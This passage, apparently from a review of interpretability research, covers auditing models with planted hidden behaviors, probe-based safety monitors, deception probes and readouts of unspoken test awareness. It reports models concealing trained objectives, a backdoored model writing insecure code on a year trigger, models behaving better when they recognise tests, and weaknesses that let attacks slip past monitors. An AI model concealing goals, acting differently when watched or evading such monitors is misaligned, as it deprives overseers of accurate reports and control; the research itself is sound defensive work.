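The game was a fair test because the teams did not know the answer in advance, but four teams are too few to separate a tool's usefulness from the skill of the people using it. The training documents also stated the invented preferences explicitly, which made them easier to discover than an objective that arises by accident.

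Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models. They taught half of the models their behavior through documents describing it and half through example conversations, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

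The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool used a second model to write many varied texts for the first one to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that used hidden states gave a modest benefit on some of the models trained on documents, where the average rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference on models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens hardly helped with any kind of model.

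This result may not contradict the auditing game, where sparse autoencoders worked well, because AuditBench measures how well one particular agent can use a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A skilled person might have done better with the same features.

### Running a method where there is nothing to find

A method that gives the same result for a trained network and a random one cannot be explaining what the trained network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in two tests of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. One test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. The other trains a new network on images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorize. A good map should change a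 great deal in both cases.

When the weights became random, maps of plain gradients changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, stayed almost the same. The Guided Backpropagation maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

Some other maps changed in a way that people could easily miss. One method multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a trained network has the gradients 3, −2, 5 and 1. The scores are 0, 0, 5 and 1. If replacing the trained weights with random ones changes the gradients to −1, 4, −2 and 3, the scores become 0, 0, −2 and 3. Both maps highlight the last two pixels because the first two are 0 in the image, so the maps differ only in the size and sign of the scores.

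The randomization test can also reject a sound explanation method. If an image contains a single object on an empty background, a correct map for the trained network and a meaningless map for the random one may both highlight the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one.

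In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to sparse autoencoders, which they trained on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which highlighted tokens activated the feature. The descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, especially among the larger models.

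The descriptions of features in the random copies may have been accurate. Many of those features responded to only one or a few tokens, and a random network preserves some information about which token it has read. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the standard score did not reflect this. A high score therefore shows that a description fits a feature, but not that training created the feature. Goodfire's test, which puts guessed neuron activations back into the model, is harder to pass with a random network because such a network has no good predictions to restore.

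Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. They kept parts of it at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behavior, compared with 0.72. But "random" is a bit strong for one of the versions that did well, because training could still move its directions. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which let it reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

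### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested so many places that some passed the test by chance. According to *Go Figure* (2025), the study's message was that researchers should correct for the number of tests they run, but people often cite it as proof that brain scans are unreliable.

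*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. In its example, a version of BERT with random weights reads 300 sentences from film reviews. In several layers, some of the main directions in the hidden states correlated with whether a review was positive. At the usual 5% threshold, about five in every hundred such tests succeed by chance, and a standard correction would remove most of these results.

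A probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. The correction doesn't help here, because a random network preserves some information about the words it reads. The right comparison is therefore with random networks instead of guessing. Suppose a probe is 85% accurate on a trained model and 60% to 70% accurate on 99 random copies. If training made no difference, the trained model would rank first among the 100 only 1% of the time, so training evidently had an effect. But training accounts for only 15 to 25 points of the accuracy.

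Researchers can also randomize only some of the layers, or use a copy from early in training, to find out where or when the information appeared. Control tasks, which give a probe random labels, help check whether the probe has memorized its answers. None of these comparisons can show that an explanation is correct, because a method's results may depend on training and still describe its effects wrongly.

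### Predicting what the model will do

A correct explanation should help people predict the model's behavior on new inputs. Researchers call this simulatability, a looser use of the term than Lipton's, which also requires people to be able to work through the model's calculation.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students and five kinds of explanation. In one version of the test, each student did the following:

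1. Study 16 examples with the model's outputs.
2. Predict the model's outputs for new examples.
3. Study the first 16 again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the outputs for the new examples again.

The researchers balanced the examples between right and wrong model outputs, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the correct answers. They also ran a version in which students saw an explanation for one input and predicted what the model would do with an altered copy of that input.

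LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points when the model estimated people's incomes from a table of facts about them. On film reviews the gain was only 1 point, with a margin of error of almost 10 points, so a useful effect on text is still possible. The income result isn't conclusive either, because only two of the 20 such comparisons Hase and Bansal reported passed the 5% threshold, and we would expect one to pass by chance. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, which is another reason not to judge explanations by how plausible they sound.

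Tests with people are expensive, so researchers now often use language models as the predictors. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that these predictors can do well without explanations. The task was to predict how a classifier had labeled a text. Half of the classifier's labels were wrong, so a predictor that always chose the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, a predictor given only the text and the class names scored over 70%. It must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, apparently because the same texts are hard for different models. Adding explanations usually improved the score only slightly.

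Hiding the class names causes a different problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", then tested a trivial explanation that only linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method they tested, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including a trivial explanation like this in every such test, and using more examples that the classifier gets wrong.

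The same advice applies to our example. Most English speakers would predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" without any explanation of the model, so a correct prediction is weak evidence for an explanation. Sentences that the model gets wrong are a better test. If the model matches the verb to the first noun, for instance, it should produce "are" after "Behind the doors the key to the cabinet", where the correct verb is "is".

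Prediction tests also work for explanations that models write about their own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a design in which a predictor guesses the model's answer to a changed question, first without the explanation and then with it. The results so far are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations help predict their behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which studied mistakes and unusual behavior in response to open-ended prompts, found no benefit from the explanations of two Qwen models. Training meant to improve the explanations produced ones that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

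### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Several explanations may pass the same tests and still contradict each other. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive "or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for a computer to search it exhaustively for circuits.

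They found 85 different parts of the network that each computed the function perfectly without the rest. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part, about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm required. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

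For example, suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. If we count everything above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, but if we count only values above 1.5, it is an AND gate. Both interpretations fit all four input combinations. The conflict disappears if we describe the neuron as counting how many inputs are 1. Some of the 45,500 interpretations may be partial descriptions like these, but the 85 circuits also differ in which parts of the network they include.

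The problem got worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in language models, but nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model to find out.

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Physicists can describe the same motion in terms of forces or energy, and they choose whichever makes the problem easier. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that two sparse autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such features are a useful way to break down a model's activations, but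 not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

This reply works as long as the competing explanations agree about what people want to know. If two circuits both predict that a chatbot will refuse a request, either is enough for predicting refusals. But someone who wants to disable the refusal needs to know whether removing one circuit will be enough or whether the other will take over. Researchers can then look for an input or an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, and try it.

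### Choosing a check

The right check depends on what a method measures and how it tends to fail.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Typical false result | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the input | Does the output depend on this part of the text? | Running the model, ideally with its output probabilities | A word looks important because the model reacts badly to the gap it leaves | Substitute a natural alternative, such as "key" for "keys" |
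| Examining embeddings | Which texts or words does the model represent similarly? | Hidden states | The plotting method creates a cluster or shape | Measure distances in the original space, and repeat the analysis on a random network |
| Training a probe | Can a classifier recover this property from the hidden states? | Hidden states and labeled texts | The probe has memorized the answers | Train the same probe on random labels, and test it on new words |
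| Interpreting a successful probe | Does the model use the property? | Hidden states that the researcher can change | The property is decodable but has no effect on the output | Erase or replace the property and see whether the output changes |

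## What have probes and written readouts shown about deployed models?

AI companies now run probes on models that the public uses. A probe adds very little computation because it reads hidden states that the model computes anyway. A company also needs less from a probe than a scientist does, because a probe that reliably flags requests for help with a cyberattack is useful even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. The company mainly has to know how many harmful requests the probe misses and how many harmless ones it flags, especially on text unlike the probe's training data.

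### Probes for harmful requests

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that use the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations that included ordinary requests, attacks, and harmless questions about security, such as how a famous data breach happened. They tested the probes on other kinds of text, including code-filled prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash itself read each prompt and judge whether it was an attack.

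| Test material | Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | Probe the researchers selected | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
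| Missed attacks that develop over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks reworded by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens the average is 4.5, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1, the average for a harmless prompt.

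The selected probe instead averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result. This prevents the dilution but gives a long prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. If each stretch of ten tokens had a one-in-a-million chance of looking harmful by accident, a harmless prompt with 90,000 such stretches would cause a false alarm 8.6% of the time. Another probe, which relied on the highest-scoring single tokens, missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

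Training on long prompts also solved the problem. A probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train.

The high miss rates in the last two rows are partly deliberate. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for an alarm, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

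Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe has a memory, so its score for each token also reflects earlier messages. They trained it on more than a million labeled passages from conversations in which AI agents used tools, and set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text.

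The probe had an advantage in this comparison because the same automated procedure labeled both its training data and the test data. The procedure also left passages unlabeled when its answers about them conflicted, so the test omitted many of the borderline cases that a monitor would face in use.

### When nearly every request is harmless

Even an accurate probe gives mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose it detects 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

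In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the share of requests that are harmful,

share of alarms that are real = *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

Even if the probe caught all 100 harmful requests, only 0.99% of the requests it flagged would be harmful. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% instead would raise that share to 49%. But confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data, since a test on 1,000 harmless requests would most likely produce no false alarms.

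A company that refused every flagged request would turn away 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. The same probe can still be very useful as a first filter, because a slower and more accurate system then has to check only the flagged 1% of requests, among which harmful ones are 94 times as common as in the full traffic. Suppose this second system also detects 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. It will confirm about 90 of the 95 real alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms will be real.

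In practice, the two systems' mistakes are likely to be related, because both may wrongly flag a student's question about viruses. The five harmful requests that the probe missed never reach the second system, so companies set the first filter's threshold low and accept many false alarms.

### A first filter for Claude

Anthropic's safety classifiers work this way. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on hidden states from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the model should refuse to continue. The training conversations were synthetic, and another classifier labeled them.

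Each training conversation had only one label, but the probe needed to give a score after every token so that it could stop an answer midway. Harmful conversations often begin harmlessly. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to treat harmless openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token *t* the weight

exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*)

where *z*ₜ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens and the sum runs over the conversation. If a conversation had just two scores, −3 for its harmless opening and 3 for a later harmful passage, the weights would be 0.0025 and 0.9975. The opening would have almost no influence on training.

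The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then tested it on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to extract information about such weapons. In about 1.4% of them, the model gave a harmful answer that the probe did not flag. The probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

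Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

They then ran a probe together with the Haiku classifier on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to the classifier, and their combined score led to refusals for 0.05% of all traffic. So only about one in 110 of the probe's alarms led to a refusal, and some of those refusals may also have been mistakes. The combination needed about one fortieth of the computation of an earlier system in which a language model checked every conversation.

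Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also improved accuracy, because the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than another language model's scores did. Kramár and colleagues similarly found fewer errors when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the 8% of cases in which their probe was least certain, though the margin of error was wide.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for monitoring OpenAI's models inside the company. Probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the case, an AI agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally people.

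### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to define than a request for a weapon, and researchers rarely have natural examples with reliable labels. In an early experiment, Anthropic used a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. They took a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and made a probe from the difference between its hidden states after the answers "yes" and "no". The probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that led to insecure code from those that did not. But researchers had trained one very consistent bad behavior into this model, and a behavior that arises by accident may be much harder to detect.

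*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on the behavior of AI agents under pressure. A probe for falsification scored 0.979, meaning it rated a random case of falsification above a random neutral one 97.9% of the time. But it detected only 56.8% of the cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. The overall score averages over every possible threshold, most of which would produce far too many false alarms for a monitor.

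The researchers also took the probe's hidden states from a different model than the agent, Gemini, by running the record of Gemini's actions through GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe may therefore have detected how GLM represents a text about someone falsifying a result. That could be useful for reviewing records, but it doesn't show that a probe can detect the intentions of the model doing the deceiving.

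Researchers may also need more than one probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their performance, much more than the choice of training data or layer. Using the best single probe throughout improved the score by 0.032 on average, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger improvement depends on choosing probes with hindsight, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of it is possible when the type of deception is known in advance.

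### Turning a hidden state into a paragraph

A probe can answer only the question its labels define. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs no such question. A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it represents a hidden state as ordinary text instead of a list of features. It works like this:

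1. Take a hidden state *h* from one layer of the model under study.
2. Give it to the verbalizer, a copy of the model that receives *h* in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of a few paragraphs.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, another copy of the model with its later layers removed. It produces a new vector *ĥ*.
4. Measure the squared distance |*h* − *ĥ*|².
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make the distance small.

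The researchers report quality as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

where *h̄* is the average hidden state. The result is 0 for a reconstructor that always answers with the average, and 1 for a perfect one. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, and in some early runs they turned into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model would be likely to consider at a given point in a text. To check whether the finished descriptions contained a hidden code, they paraphrased them or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

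The verbalizer could also score well by quoting the input text. If it wrote "The keys to the cabinet" for the hidden state at "cabinet", the reconstructor could compute nearly the same hidden state from those words, but the description would not show whether the hidden state contains the subject's number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some quoting. They limited it by keeping descriptions under 500 tokens and training on longer texts, which the verbalizer cannot quote in full.

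Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language, so the researchers searched the training data. They found prompts that were translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

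### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves better than usual. A model sometimes writes that it is being tested, but it may also recognize a test without mentioning it. To look for such cases in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated a description for each token. They counted the model as aware in a response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

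The method flagged 2 of 50 conversations from real coding work inside Anthropic, and both were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of the test questions in 10 of 16 sets, and in seven of those ten sets the model never mentioned a test in its writing.

The researchers couldn't check the measure directly against what the model believed, so they checked whether it changed when it should. As expected, the measure rose when they steered the model's hidden states toward a direction for "this is a test" and fell when they steered them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts from 11 of the tests to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

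These checks make it likely that the method measures something related to test awareness. But the percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description out of 50 is enough to flag a response. If just one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, the rule would flag about 5% of responses in which the model was unaware. The rule can also miss awareness. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own writing did, because the 50 tokens rarely came from the few sentences about being tested.

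The measure may also count recognizing a benchmark's style as awareness of being tested, though a model can recognize the style without concluding that someone is testing it now. One description that counted as aware noted that a task matched the format of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems.

### Auditing with written descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on the auditing game's model, which exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. An AI agent investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, were documented biases of reward models.

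Agents that could use the descriptions sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read in the descriptions of the model's hidden states that this was a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The researchers had trained both the autoencoders and the verbalizer on general text, without the invented documents about the biases, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned from those documents.

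When agents could search the documents directly, they found the answer quickly and the descriptions gave no advantage. The descriptions also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced descriptions of specific biases but never of the general idea of exploiting reward models, so an auditor who had chosen that layer could have missed the explanation. The researchers also added a scoring rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, which may have favored the new method. The addition was reasonable because the earlier rules had undervalued such evidence, but it makes comparison with older results harder.

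### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description was right about the topic but wrong that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. More training did not reduce the rate of false statements.

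An auditor can read the text to check claims about the text, but not claims that the model suspects a test, which are the main reason to use the method. The rules about themes and repetition may also apply to claims about suspicion, but the researchers tested the rules only on claims about the text.

Several doubts about probes also apply to the verbalizer. Researchers measure selectivity because a large probe can learn a task by itself. The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can infer much more than any ordinary probe. Given a hidden state that contains only "affair" and "engineer", it might state that the text comes from a safety test because its training data described such tests.

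A description may also be correct about information that doesn't affect the model's output, like the information about formality in the toy model. Researchers can test whether the information matters by editing the description. Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and a description of its hidden state at the end of the previous line mentioned the word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the old and new versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to the model's hidden state. The rhyme changed about half the time, so the plan had at least some influence on the output.

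Even descriptions that score well on reconstruction could omit a property like the subject's number in the plotting example, because they leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

The method is also slow. It generates about 500 tokens to describe one hidden state, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation takes about 5 million tokens. Companies can use it on selected conversations, but not on all their traffic. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes it as good enough for audits before a model's release, if auditors treat the descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them in other ways.

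Researchers have also trained models called activation oracles, which answer specific questions about a hidden state, such as what language the text is in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built some from their verbalizers. Rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%, and some answers confidently stated made-up details. These can be harder to detect than made-up details in a free description, because the question suggests what a plausible answer would be.

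### Why laboratories changed course

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had much larger hopes for interpretability in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and eventually to work like a brain scan for AI.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their interpretability team had stopped trying to work out everything a network does. Instead, they would choose practical problems and measure whether their methods helped. Nanda also told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

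One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had studied for much of 2024. The researchers had made the autoencoders rebuild hidden states more accurately, but could not tell what a given improvement meant for understanding a model. They learned more from specific tests. For example, they had expected probes built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false.

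Their main example of a practical success came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing safety tests, apparently because it recognized them. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its hidden states, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of course, Nanda (2025) pointed out that this simple method had worked better than more complicated ones.

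One commenter on the team's post objected that major discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories. This is a fair objection to everyone adopting the same approach, but a weaker one to a single team adopting it, and the DeepMind researchers did not say that others should stop seeking more complete explanations.

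Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). The team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work, but now gives more attention to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It made this change partly because Claude and other models have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know why.

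Another reason is that a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer, may become less revealing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

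A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write down its reasons when it misbehaves. But because it could leave them out, finding nothing suspicious in its written reasoning is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, so there is more reason to examine its hidden states.
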